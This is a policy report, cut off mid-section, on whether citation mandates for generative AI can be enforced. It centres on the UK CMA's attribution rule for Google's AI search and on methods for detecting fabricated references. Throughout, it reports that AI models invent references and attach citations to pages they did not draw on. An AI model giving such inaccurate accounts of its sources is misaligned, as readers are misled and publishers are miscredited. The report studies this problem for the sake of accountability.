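# Whether Citation and Attribution Mandates for Generative AI Can Be Enforced

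## How AI systems cite sources and what enforcing a citation rule involves

Most chatbots and AI search tools can cite sources in their answers, with a link after a sentence, a numbered note, or a list beside the answer. Citations let readers check the answer, and they give the people who wrote the underlying material some credit and perhaps a visit to their site. An attribution mandate is a binding rule that an AI system, or a person using one, must credit sources in what it publishes or shows. The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), imposed one on Google's search engine in June 2026 with its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026).

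A citation rule is hard to enforce because a citation can look correct and still be wrong, and some errors are much harder to catch than others. The difficulty depends largely on how the AI system produced the citation.

### Three routes to a citation

A language model learns patterns from a huge body of text and writes its answer one fragment at a time. If a user asks for a reference and the model has no search tool, it writes the reference in the same way, without looking the work up. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 research papers, calls this the parametric approach, after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

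A model that cites from memory may invent a work, join a real author to a title that author never wrote, or name a real work that has nothing to do with the statement. Early versions of ChatGPT worked without retrieval, and Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) note in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that such models commonly produced broken links and made-up titles and authors. They also consider these inventions relatively easy to spot, which helps an enforcer.

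The most common design in the research that Schreieder and his co-authors surveyed retrieves documents first and gives them to the model to answer from. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Google, which uses it for the AI answers in its search engine, also calls it grounding. In the process described in OpenAI's guide to citation formatting, the developer's software gives each retrieved item a short identifier. The model writes that identifier inside a marker next to the sentence the item should support, and the software turns the marker into a link. The guide tells developers to instruct the model never to invent an identifier, and it lists validation as a step before anything reaches the user. These precautions suggest that models sometimes cite items that were not retrieved.

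Software can ensure that a citation points to a real passage. Anthropic's *Citations*, a feature for developers who build on the company's Claude models, splits each document into sentences and returns every citation with the exact passage and its position. Anthropic describes these citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents", but a valid pointer can still lead to a sentence that does not support the claim.

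Citations can also be missing. Anthropic advises developers who extract data field by field to check that each field has a citation, because the system does not guarantee one. xAI's *Citations* documentation explains that the company leaves it to its Grok models when and where to cite. Separately, xAI returns a list of every web address the system came across while searching, including irrelevant pages. This list is little help to someone who wants to check one sentence.

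The hardest error to see occurs when the model answers from memory and then cites a retrieved page that happens to match. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call the citation marker "a promise about provenance" and show how easily it can be broken. They pasted four words of a model's answer about the actor Heath Ledger into the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The citation moved to the summary, while the answer stayed the same.

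A system can also add citations after it finishes writing. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that completes a draft, then makes a second pass through the whole draft and the available evidence to add or check citations. Anthropic built its research tool this way. According to *How we built our multi-agent research system*, several AI agents search in parallel, a lead agent combines their findings, and a separate "CitationAgent" goes through the report and the documents to find where citations belong. Google Cloud offers the citation step as a separate tool, *Check grounding with RAG*, which takes a finished text and a set of reference texts and returns citations for the claims that the references support, along with an overall score from 0 to 1.

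This route is unlikely to produce fabricated sources as long as the citation step links only to documents it has. It can easily pick a page that merely covers the same topic. It can also pick one that supports the statement but played no part in producing it. Wallat and colleagues call citations found by a fresh search after the writing unfaithful by design. An earlier Google help page, *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, openly told users of the Gemini chatbot that a green highlight came with a link to similar content, though "not necessarily what the Gemini app used to generate its response". The current page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, is less explicit, saying that the links may include content "related to parts of Gemini's response".

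Wallat and colleagues' conclusion does not apply to every system that adds citations after writing the text. Anthropic's CitationAgent works from documents that the other agents consulted. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes a family of methods that trace sources afterwards using signals inside the model, such as attention patterns, which record how strongly each part of the text influences the next. These methods try to identify what the model relied on, but they require extra computation.

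A chatbot with web search can cite pages it retrieved and, in the same answer, generate other references from its training alone. The citations look similar, so readers usually can't tell how each one was produced.

### One answer, three tests

Suppose a user asks a chatbot with web search why people taking simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, should avoid grapefruit juice. The chatbot replies in three sentences, each with a citation. The answer and its sources below are fictional, but the pharmacology is real.

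| Sentence in the answer | Source it cites | What lies behind the citation |
|---|---|---|
| Grapefruit juice raises the level of simvastatin in the blood. | A 2019 journal article by Harlow and Venn | No such article exists. The model wrote the reference from memory. |
| The effect of one glass can last for more than a day. | A hospital's leaflet for patients | The leaflet is real and warns against the juice. It contains nothing about how long the effect lasts. |
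| The juice blocks an enzyme in the gut wall that breaks the drug down. | Lecture notes from a school of pharmacy | The notes explain the enzyme correctly. The model wrote the sentence from memory and cited the notes because the wording matched. |

All three citations are defective, but a fact-checker who looked only at the answer would find no errors, because all three sentences are true.

The journal article fails the existence test, which checks only whether the cited work or page exists. Someone with no knowledge of pharmacology can apply the test by searching the journal's contents for 2019.

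The hospital leaflet exists, but the citation to it lacks support. A citation has support when a reader who opens the source finds the statement backed there. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a test from earlier work by Rashkin and colleagues, in which "According to" and the source's name are put before the statement and a human reader judges whether the result is acceptable. "According to the leaflet, the effect of one glass can last for more than a day" fails this test. The amount of backing required is partly a convention. Google Cloud's tool treats a claim as grounded only if the reference texts back all of it, so a leaflet that said the effect "lingers" would still fail.

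The problem with the lecture notes is faithfulness. A citation is faithful when the model drew the statement from the source it cites. Wallat and colleagues set three conditions for this: the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. The lecture notes meet the first two conditions but not the third, because the chatbot would have written the same sentence without them.

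*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) argues that a model's inputs and outputs alone can't show whether it took a fact from a document or from memory, since the text can be identical either way. Van Dort and Heuss examined the internals of one small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found signs that the decision to cite can be made in parallel with the answer instead of following from it. They tested only that model on short factual questions, so large commercial systems may not work the same way. The finding does show that a citation need not be a record of how the answer was produced.

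A citation can therefore pass one test and fail another. For example, a model can use a source that does not support what it writes. If the leaflet told patients to avoid grapefruit juice throughout their treatment, and the model turned this into a claim about how long the effect of one glass lasts, the model would have used the leaflet, but the leaflet would not support the claim. Wallat and colleagues treat this as a separate case, and they would not call the citation faithful because their definition requires support. The term could mislead anyone drafting a rule, because other researchers use "faithfulness" to mean support.

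### What a mandate is for

The CMA gives two reasons for requiring attribution. It wants users to be able to check whether the content is true, and it wants publishers to sustain the value of their brands. One benefit it expects from the requirement as a whole is that publishers will keep the web traffic they need to earn money. A citation has to do different things to serve each of these aims.

A reader who wants to verify a statement needs a source that exists, supports the statement, and is easy to open, ideally at the right passage. Faithfulness adds little to this check, because a reader who follows the link to the lecture notes will find the enzyme explained there regardless of where the model got its sentence.

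Wallat and colleagues would object that documents in law or medicine are often too complex for the reader to judge whether they support an answer, so trust has to rest on how the model reached it. This objection has some merit, and selective citation strengthens it. If a model settles on an answer from memory and then looks for a page that agrees, it may cite the one retrieved page in five that does and ignore the rest. The cited page exists and supports the answer, but the reader still gets a false picture of the evidence. However, the objection applies mostly to disputed questions and to readers who cannot or will not check sources. For an ordinary factual statement, it is usually enough to check that the source exists and supports the statement.

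Faithfulness is central for publishers, because those that want credit want it for work the model used. In the grapefruit answer, the school of pharmacy gets a mention, and possibly a visitor, for notes that contributed nothing, while whoever wrote the material the model learned from gets neither. Support matters to publishers too, since the answer makes the hospital appear to vouch for a claim it never made. The worst case for a publisher may be that the model uses an article and cites nobody, which a reader cannot see. A rule that only requires citations to be accurate would not cover this case.

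Traffic is a simpler matter than credit, since it depends on whether the link is there and whether people notice and click it. A link to any supporting page can send visitors to that page's publisher, which may not be the one whose work the model drew on.

Worledge and colleagues make a related distinction between corroborative attribution, which finds a source that supports the output, and contributive attribution, which finds a source that influenced it. They use the second term for influence through the training data, but the distinction applies just as well to retrieved documents. Verifying an output requires a source that supports it, while giving credit requires knowing which sources contributed, which is hardest for outsiders to establish. The CMA's stated aims depend on both kinds of attribution, since it also wants users to understand which sources informed an AI answer.

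### What makes a citation duty enforceable

A citation duty is enforceable when its terms are clear enough to judge compliance, an outsider can detect a breach at a manageable cost, and the party it binds can comply and can be sanctioned if it doesn't. If any of these conditions is missing, the duty will not work as a rule, though it may still do some good as a statement of what regulators expect.

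The CMA's draft called for "sufficient" attribution, and the accompanying notes referred to sources that make a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google objected that significance was inherently difficult to determine and that the wording might force it to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources. The CMA conceded that both phrases were ambiguous. It spelled out the attribution duty in more detail and dropped "significant contribution", partly because it is technically difficult to work out which sources qualify. The lecture notes illustrate this difficulty, since the model had been given them and they matched its answer, but they contributed nothing to it.

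Each test for violations takes much more work than the one before. Checking that an article exists takes a search, and software can do much of it. Checking support requires reading the source against the sentence that cites it. Checking faithfulness requires either access to the model's internals or experiments that alter its documents and track how the citations change. Suppose a support check takes four minutes and an assistant issues ten million citations a day. Checking them all would take about 667,000 hours for each day's citations, while checking a sample of 400 would take about 27. The CMA cited the same problem of scale when it refused publishers' request for a dedicated complaints process, which could have meant acting on complaints from a material fraction of the several billion websites in Google's index.

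Whether providers can comply depends on how much the rule requires. Anthropic's guarantee about pointers suggests that a provider can rule out links to documents the model never received. No comparable guarantee exists that a cited document supports the claim attached to it, and in its *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* the CMA accepts that AI search features "cannot always be completely accurate". A duty never to miscite would therefore put every provider in breach from the first day, whereas a provider can meet a duty to take reasonable steps or to stay below a stated error rate. If the rule covers only accuracy, a provider can improve its record by citing less, so the rule has to specify when a citation is due as well as what makes one good.

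The last condition is that the regulator has legal power over whoever is responsible for the citations. The CMA could bind Google because in October 2025 it had designated the company as having strategic market status in search, which allows it to impose conduct requirements. It limited the rule to AI output shown to users in the UK, whose location Google already monitors. Responsibility is harder to assign for the many applications that run on another company's model. OpenAI requires developers who display its web search results to make the citations clearly visible and clickable, so a missing link may be the developer's failure rather than OpenAI's. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, there is no provider for a regulator to fine.

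## What attribution rules now require

Since 3 December 2026, Google has been legally required to take reasonable steps to credit websites accurately in the AI answers its search engine shows to UK users. This requirement appears to be the only binding rule that makes an AI provider attribute the content of its answers. Other AI transparency laws mostly cover training data or the labelling of machine-made content.

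Google's duty to attribute publishers' content is part of the Publisher Conduct Requirement, which the CMA imposed on 3 June 2026 under the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. Google must also let publishers withhold their content from its AI products, tell them how it uses that content and how users respond to it, and refrain from penalising publishers that opt out. The CMA treats opting out as the main remedy for a publisher whose work Google miscites.

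### Paragraph 8, phrase by phrase

Paragraph 8 of the CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that it attributes "Search Content" clearly and accurately in its search AI features, and that users have "a clear means to access" that content. In doing so, Google must take account of "broader end-user experience, design aesthetics and source diversity". It must also publish an explanation of its approach.

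Search Content is whatever Google's search crawler collects from publishers, and a publisher is anyone who makes content available on the web. The hospital and the school of pharmacy in the grapefruit example would both qualify as publishers. Paragraph 8 is harder to apply to the invented journal article, because no crawler can collect an article that does not exist. The CMA could say that Google credited the wrong source if the sentence came from a real page, but it is unclear whether the paragraph applies if the model wrote the sentence from memory.

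It is unclear whether Google has to credit material that a model learned in training. The CMA defines Google's search AI features to include the models that generate the responses, so this material is arguably Search Content "in" those features. The interpretative notes do not settle the question, so a regulator choosing its first case would do better to pick an answer built on retrieved pages.

Paragraph 8 covers AI Overviews, the summaries on Google's results page, and AI Mode, which answers questions in a conversation. It does not cover the Gemini assistant, although the opt-out controls do. In its January consultation, the CMA said it expected competition from other assistants to push Google to attribute content well in Gemini, but it did not expect this in search, where Google's position is much stronger. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's comment on the draft rules supports the CMA's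 reasoning about search, since the Institute judged the CMA's wider package unlikely to bring new rivals into that market (KGI, 2026). Still, a user who asks AI Mode and Gemini the same question could get the same sentence with the same faulty citation, and the rule would apply only to AI Mode.

The words "reasonable steps" make this a duty of effort. If the CMA examined 1,000 citations in AI Overviews and found 60 that did not support the sentences they were attached to, those errors alone would not establish a breach. The CMA would have to ask what Google does to catch such errors, what more it could do, and at what cost. The case against Google would be strong if it had switched off a working filter that would have cut the 60 errors to 20, only to save a little computing power. If nobody knew how to do better, Google might be complying fully. The CMA has not listed the steps it considers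 reasonable or set an acceptable error rate. One step Google described to the CMA is having human raters review sample AI Overviews and judge how well each is grounded in its inputs.

The word "clearly" concerns what users see. One publisher asked the CMA to require citations in the running text, so that users would not have to tap a link icon and look for the source in a side panel. Another wanted a prominent logo and a clickable headline that stood out more than the AI's own answer. The CMA declined to prescribe a layout because people can reasonably disagree about the best one and a fixed design could hinder innovation. An answer with no visible sources would presumably fail the test, but it is debatable whether a small icon that opens a list would pass.

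The CMA has not defined "accurately", the most important word in the paragraph. A narrow reading would require only that the link lead to the page named. The CMA wants users to be able to verify answers, which implies that the page must also support the statement. It also wants users to understand "what sources informed" the response, which implies that the model must have used the page. Requiring the page to support the statement is the most workable reading for an enforcer, since it helps users verify answers and can be checked without access to the model's internals.

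"A clear means to access" the content will usually be a link. Google may take user experience, design and source diversity into account, which gives it room to decide how many links to show and where. Source diversity could work against the publisher that contributed most. If four of an answer's five sentences came from one newspaper, Google might show that paper once beside three other sites and say it was offering a range of sources. In January the CMA said it would expect to consult Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, when judging how Google had balanced these factors, because Ofcom has duties on media plurality.

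The second half of paragraph 8 is easier to enforce, because anyone can see whether Google has published an explanation. The CMA expects the explanation to cover how Google chooses which content to attribute, how it monitors accuracy, and how publishers can identify content that Google has attributed wrongly. Google must also describe how it ensures and measures factuality and what it does about errors. It may leave out commercial information if disclosure might significantly harm its legitimate business interests, but it must tell the CMA what it left out and why. It cannot withhold information merely because publishers might opt out after learning it.

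### What changed between the draft and the final rule

The CMA published its draft on 28 January 2026 and took comments from Google, publishers and others. The final version defines attribution more precisely and requires Google to disclose less.

| Point | January draft | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Content must be "sufficiently attributed" | Google must attribute content clearly and accurately and give users a clear means to reach it |
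| Which sources need a link | Those that make a "significant contribution" to the answer | No stated threshold |
| User experience, design and source diversity | In the notes, as factors the CMA would consider | In the binding text |
| Factuality | An account of Google's steps, plus figures to help publishers decide whether to opt out | An account of Google's steps |
| Complaints about misattribution | No dedicated process | No dedicated process |
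| Independent audit at the outset | Yes | No |

Google argued that an attribution duty was unnecessary. It said it already had an incentive to credit sources, that the new opt-out would strengthen this incentive, and that the rule might worsen search and send publishers fewer clicks. The CMA agreed that the opt-out would help, since Google would have to persuade publishers to stay in. But the CMA did not think this would be enough, given Google's scale and how quickly AI search is changing.

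Many publishers and their trade bodies wanted a tougher standard than "sufficient" attribution, so they asked the CMA to require "prominent" attribution or set a minimum. Their reason was commercial, and the CMA had accepted that users are less likely to click on a source when its attribution is subtle. The CMA adopted "clearly", which is firmer than "sufficiently" but does not give publishers a right to prominence. The draft notes also included a request that Google explain how it made sources prominent enough for users to find, which the final notes omit.

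The final rule drops the "significant contribution" test, which Google had described as unworkable. The draft notes had called for a link only where a publisher's content contributed significantly, so on its face the change widens the duty. But it also creates a harder problem, because the final rule gives no other way to decide when a source must be credited.

If an AI Overview draws on eight retrieved pages and links to three, the owner of one of the other five could point to the duty to attribute Search Content in the feature. Google could reply that eight links would clutter the answer and that the three it chose represent a good range. Both could cite paragraph 8. The CMA clearly wants publishers to be confident that Google will credit them when it uses their work, and its plain-language summary, *The publisher conduct requirement*, mentions ways to flag "inaccurate or missing attribution".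 However, the interpretative notes refer only to content that Google has not attributed accurately, so a publisher has a weaker case when a credit is missing than when it is false.

Publishers and others wanted Google to release more data on factuality. In its draft notes, the CMA asked for figures that would help publishers decide whether to let Google use their work. Google replied that such figures would reveal sensitive information to rivals, have no practical use for publishers, and could help bad actors game its systems. The CMA dropped the request because publishing figures for Google alone, with no other services' figures to compare them to, would in its view disadvantage the company. It also said it had seen no evidence that Google was less factual than comparable services.

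The point about comparison is reasonable, but it supports asking every provider to publish figures more than it supports asking none. The lack of evidence that Google does worse is also less reassuring when providers do not have to publish comparable measurements. Still, publishers may have lost less than it seems, because factuality and attribution differ. The grapefruit answer would score 100% for factuality despite three defective citations. In a document about AI Overviews, Google lists factuality, length, format and clarity among the qualities it reviews, but a figure for any of these would be of little use in judging whether the citations are sound. A publisher would need the share of citations that support the statements attached to them, which the draft did not specifically call for.

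Publishers also wanted a way to get errors corrected. Iconic Media, a local news publisher, told the CMA that it could not check AI answers by hand at the necessary scale. It asked for alerts showing where its content appeared, tools to flag mistakes, and rapid correction. Google pointed to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below its AI answers, which bring in hundreds of thousands of pieces of feedback a day worldwide. Google considers this feedback in aggregate, so a publisher that clicks a button has no assurance of a reply or a correction.

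The CMA acknowledged these limits but judged a dedicated process too burdensome. It cited the number of websites that might complain and noted that the same query can produce different answers each time. The problem behind a complaint is therefore hard to reproduce and fix. Google could still run a narrower process, for example by accepting complaints that include a saved copy of the answer and looking for patterns among them. In January the CMA suggested a simple form on which publishers could give their reasons for blocking a page, but the final rule does not require one.

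The CMA instead expects publishers to protect themselves by withdrawing the affected content. Google must offer opt-outs for whole directories of a website from 3 December 2026, but it has until 3 March 2027 to offer them for single pages. Until then, a newspaper that objects to how Google presents one health article may have to withdraw its entire health section, the kind of outcome the CMA warned of in January. Even page-level opt-outs penalise the publisher for Google's mistake, because a withdrawn page loses any visitors the AI answers were sending it.

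Publishers also need to know when attribution has gone wrong to use the opt-out well. Google must give them figures on how often their content appears in AI answers and how often users click through. The CMA expects these figures to include data on where Google attributes the content, but does not ask for the text of the answers. A hospital could learn that its leaflet appeared 40,000 times last month without learning that Google had cited it for a claim that isn't in the leaflet. Publishers could collect the answers with automated software, but the CMA noted that Google's terms of service forbid this.

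### How the CMA will check compliance

Much of the evidence will come from Google. Under the CMA's *Notice under Section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, Google's first report is due on 3 January 2027 and its second on 3 July 2027, followed by one each year. Google must also appoint a compliance officer, who must declare that they have taken reasonable steps to satisfy themselves that each report is complete and accurate.

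The first report will show little about how well attribution works, because it covers 3 June to 3 December 2026 and the duty was in force only on the last day. The July report will be the first to cover a sustained period under the rule, more than a year after the CMA imposed it.

On attribution, Google must describe its approach in detail, explain the steps it took and any changes it made, and supply copies of everything it published under paragraph 8. It must also explain how it assessed its own compliance, report the methods and results of any audits, and say how it handled others' concerns. The CMA wants enough supporting data and internal documents to verify the account. But the notice specifies no measure of citation accuracy that Google must report, although the CMA does ask for figures on the opt-out controls, such as the number of publishers using them. Google could therefore send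 a long and truthful description of its attribution system without saying how often the system gets a citation wrong. The CMA has the power to demand that figure and would be wise to do so before the July report.

The public will see less of each report than the CMA does. After receiving a report, the CMA expects to order Google to publish a summary or a non-confidential version, and the CMA will decide what Google must include. The CMA also dropped the independent audit it had proposed for the start of the regime, although it can still commission outside experts if it has concerns.

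The CMA must also keep the requirement under review, considering whether Google is complying, whether the rule is working, and whether to change, revoke or enforce it. To judge the attribution duty, the CMA says it may look at how many links appear in AI answers and how often, or at evidence of users' trust, but neither measures accuracy. Google could double the number of links by adding pages on the same topic, whether or not they supported the text. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, said that the measures would help users "better understand and trust the information presented to them", as Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press. But trust is an even weaker guide than the number of links, because users might well trust an answer more when it has many links, and they would be worse off if the links were bad.

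If the CMA suspects a breach, it can open a formal investigation and then order Google to change its conduct. The Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, with further daily fines of up to 5% of daily turnover while a breach continues. People who suffer loss from a breach can also sue. But Google could argue that it took reasonable steps and so did not breach the duty. If that failed, it could argue that it had a reasonable excuse, which under the Act protects a company from a fine.

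The interpretative notes describe what the CMA expects, but Google may take a different approach if it can demonstrate that this meets the requirement. The requirement lasts until 10 October 2030, when Google's current designation ends, unless the CMA changes or revokes it sooner.

### What Google had changed by the deadline

Google acted on the opt-out first, launching a switch in Search Console, its tool for website owners, on the day the CMA imposed the requirement. According to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* (2026), the switch lets owners decide whether their pages appear in AI Mode and in AI Overviews, including those in Google's Discover feed.

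Google's guide for website owners refers readers to a separate page on "attribution and factuality in Search generative AI features" for an account of how Google selects and shows supporting links. Paragraph 8 requires Google to explain both. It is for the CMA to decide whether the page is detailed enough.

Some sources have also become more visible. Android Central's *Google is giving a big credibility upgrade to AI overviews in Search* describes new labels for "Preferred Sources" in AI Overviews and AI Mode, a more prominent row of articles, and wider use of a "Highly Cited" label for original reporting. These changes may help readers notice good journalism, but they do not show whether a cited page supports the sentence it is attached to.

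A month before the deadline, *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google had nothing to announce about adding more AI search data to Search Console. Eight days later, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) found that some publishers wanted click data before they changed any settings. Their caution is sensible, since publishers that don't know how many visitors AI answers send them can't tell how much traffic they would lose by opting out. It also weakens the CMA's plan, which relies partly on the threat of withdrawal to make Google attribute content well.

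By 5 December, two days after the deadline, there appeared to be no public finding on whether Google had complied.

### AI assistants on the search choice screen

*The tiger awakes*, an overview by the law firm Steptoe, lists two other requirements the CMA has imposed on Google from 17 June 2026, one on fair ranking in search results and one on letting users move their data. A proposal published on 23 September could indirectly bring other companies' AI assistants into the regime.

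Rijo (2026), in *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*, reports that the choice screen, on which people pick their default search service, would have twelve places and that AI assistants could compete for them. Users of Chrome on desktop computers and Apple's mobile devices would not be able to skip the screen, and they could try their choice for at least a week. Comments closed on 9 October. The CMA published the responses on 26 October and was still analysing them (*Google's general search services*, 2026).

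A regulator can use a choice screen to influence attribution by companies it has not designated. The CMA could allow an assistant onto the screen only if it credited its sources, and remove it if it stopped. This condition would be simpler to enforce than a fine because the company would have to show that it qualified. But it would apply only to companies that wanted a place for their assistants, and only while they valued the place enough to comply. The proposal is not yet binding, so it creates no attribution duty for ChatGPT, Claude or any other assistant.

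### Laws that are easily mistaken for citation mandates

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including where the data came from or who owns it, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when they collected it. A reader of the grapefruit answer might learn from such a summary that the developer trained its model on public web pages and licensed medical journals, but not where the sentence about the gut enzyme came from. A developer can comply with AB 2013 even if its chatbot invents its references.

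Labelling laws are meant to show that AI produced something. California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) applies to providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. They must offer a free tool for detecting content their systems made, embed hidden information about origin in that content, and let users add a visible label. The Act covers images, video and audio but not text, so it does not apply to a written answer with citations. China's labelling rules do cover text, and require both visible labels and hidden markers. India also has rules on labelling synthetic media. None of these labels identifies whose work the AI relied on.

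The word "provenance" adds to the confusion. Labelling laws usually use it to mean a record of which system created a file and when, while research on citations uses it to mean the document that a statement came from. A provider could attach a flawless creation record to an answer and still cite a page that does not support the answer.

The European Union's AI Act contains both types of duty. Article 50 requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to mark AI-generated content in a form software can detect. Those who use AI to produce deepfakes must disclose it. Those who publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Article 53 requires suppliers of general-purpose models to publish a summary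 of their training content and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. None of these duties requires a chatbot to cite a source for a particular statement or to cite the correct one.

Copyright law already requires attribution in some cases. In the UK, someone who relies on the exception for quotation must generally acknowledge the source. German law has a similar duty for many permitted uses, and Australian authors have a legal right to be credited for their work. These rules could apply when an AI answer reproduces a passage of an article. They protect the author's expression and not the underlying facts, so an answer that restates an article's findings in new words will usually fall outside them. Enforcement falls mainly to the author, who has to notice the use first. A reader misled by a false citation would have no claim under these rules.

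Beyond these, no binding rule in the EU, Germany, China, India, Australia or the US states appears to require AI providers to cite accurately the sources behind their answers. The European Commission is investigating whether Google's use of online content for AI breaks competition law, and the CMA is following that case. The investigation may lead to new obligations but does not itself impose any. Courts and professional bodies hold lawyers responsible for invented citations in their filings, but that duty falls on the AI system's user, not its provider.

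## Checking that a cited source exists

Checking that a source exists is the easiest of the three tests, partly because public databases hold records of most scholarly work. Crossref registers identifiers for publications, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar index research papers, and PubMed covers medicine. The main difficulty is that a work may exist even if a search doesn't find it.

### From a reference to a verdict

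Suppose the chatbot in the grapefruit example had given its invented article by Harlow and Venn a title, a journal, page numbers and a DOI, the permanent code that publishers assign to articles. A checking program starts by splitting the reference into these fields, and it can make mistakes even at this step. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports that GROBID, a common program for reading references out of PDFs, sometimes extracted only about 10 references from a paper that had 50. An enforcer should have less trouble than a journal working from PDFs, because a chatbot's answer is already plain text.

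The program then looks up the DOI. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026), which checked AI-generated physics references, tried the link when the DOI failed and searched for the title when the link failed too. The program also has to compare the record behind the identifier with the reference itself, because models sometimes attach a real identifier to an invented reference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) describes an invented reference whose identifier opened a real paper with a different title and authors. In *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a checker that only tested whether DOIs worked caught 22% of the faulty references.

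Most of the work falls to title matching. The program searches the databases for the title and scores the closest result, often with this formula:

similarity = 1 − (single-character changes needed ÷ length of the longer title)

Sakai and colleagues set the threshold for a match at 0.9, as do Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) in *GhostCite*. An 80-character title can then differ from the record by eight characters and still match. Xu and colleagues found that only 0.4% of real papers scored 0.9 or lower, compared with 50.3% of model-generated references. The threshold allows for typing errors, but it also lets some invented references through. Changing "men" to "women" takes only two edits, so the title of a made-up study of women would easily match an otherwise identical title of a real study of men.

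Comparing authors and years catches some of these. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026) accepts a reference only if the title scores at least 0.9, the author list scores at least 0.5, and the first author's surname matches exactly.

If nothing matches, a person searches the web and, where possible, opens the journal. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, checked the pages where the cited work should have been. If Harlow and Venn's article should start on page 211 and that page is in the middle of an asthma study, the reference is false. A mismatch like this is much stronger evidence than an empty search result.

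### Telling an invention from an error

Web pages need a different test, since no database lists them all. The program requests the address and reads the code the server returns. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, looked up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages. They classed a link as stale if the archive had a copy, meaning that the page once existed, and as hallucinated if it did not. This method can misclassify a real page that the archive never saved, such as a leaflet deep in a hospital's website.

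Some servers also refuse automated requests, so a live page can look dead. Rao and colleagues did not count a "forbidden" response as a failure, and when they opened a sample of these pages in a real browser, 99.7% were live.

When a search fails to find a real scholarly work, the usual reason is that the database doesn't include it. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 access to several databases and found that it tended to flag a reference as soon as one of them returned no match. It wrongly flagged 48% of the real references. It is safer to treat one failed search as inconclusive and flag a reference only when several databases return no match.

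Databases can also contain entries for works that do not exist. Google Scholar creates entries for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented reference can get an entry once enough people copy it. Xu and colleagues found one faulty reference to AugMix, a machine-learning paper, in 16 conference papers, and Google Scholar showed 220 citations to it. A checker that accepts such entries as proof will miss the most widely copied errors.

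A reference can also name a real work but get its details wrong. *CiteCheck* (2026) treats this as a minor hallucination and keeps its most serious label for references with no plausible match. *CiteAudit* (2026) is stricter and counts a reference as hallucinated unless all its essential details match an authoritative source. The choice of definition can greatly change the count. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) confirmed 30 fabricated references in computing education research. Thirteen were entirely invented, and the other 17 put at least some invented authors on a real title, so a checker that compared only titles would have passed them.

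Regulators should count invented works separately from real works cited with wrong details. Readers can usually find a real paper despite a wrong author list, but the list credits people who did not write the paper, which is a serious fault under an attribution rule. An enforcer who takes a reference directly from a chatbot knows the chatbot made any mistake in it, whereas a journal has to work out whether a machine or a careless author did.

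### Fabricated references in published papers

Research papers provide the largest body of evidence, because authors have been pasting AI-written references into them and anyone can check the results.

The largest study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers but did not judge references individually. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers that authors post before peer review, and from PubMed Central (PMC), which holds published biomedical articles. A title search matched 95.1% of references. Zhao and colleagues then removed non-academic sources, repaired badly extracted titles and searched Google Scholar for what was left.

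Some references still had no match, but their share was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Zhao and colleagues treat that share as the normal error rate and count only the rise above it as fabrication. If 1.0% of references had no match before ChatGPT and 1.4% had no match afterwards, they would estimate that 0.4% were fabricated, without identifying which ones.

By August 2025, the estimated rates of fabricated references were 1.91% in SSRN, 0.39% in arXiv, 0.27% in PMC and 0.21% in bioRxiv. Zhao and colleagues estimated a total of 146,932 for 2025, assuming the trend held to the end of the year. The method would overestimate fabrication if references had become harder to match after 2022 for some other reason. But the rates were higher in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, which suggests that AI is the main cause.

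An audit in *The Lancet* flagged individual references and found far fewer fakes than Zhao and colleagues did. According to Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026), the audit found 4,046 fakes among 97.1 million references in PMC's open-access papers, or about one in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues' figure for PMC is about one in 370. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of biomedical papers with an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

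The gap is partly because the audit's total goes back to 2023, when fabrication was rarer. The audit also left out references without a PubMed identifier, as Practical Neurology notes, and an invented article is less likely to have one. Readers therefore need to know what was counted to interpret a fabrication rate.

Studies of computer science conferences rely more on checking by hand:

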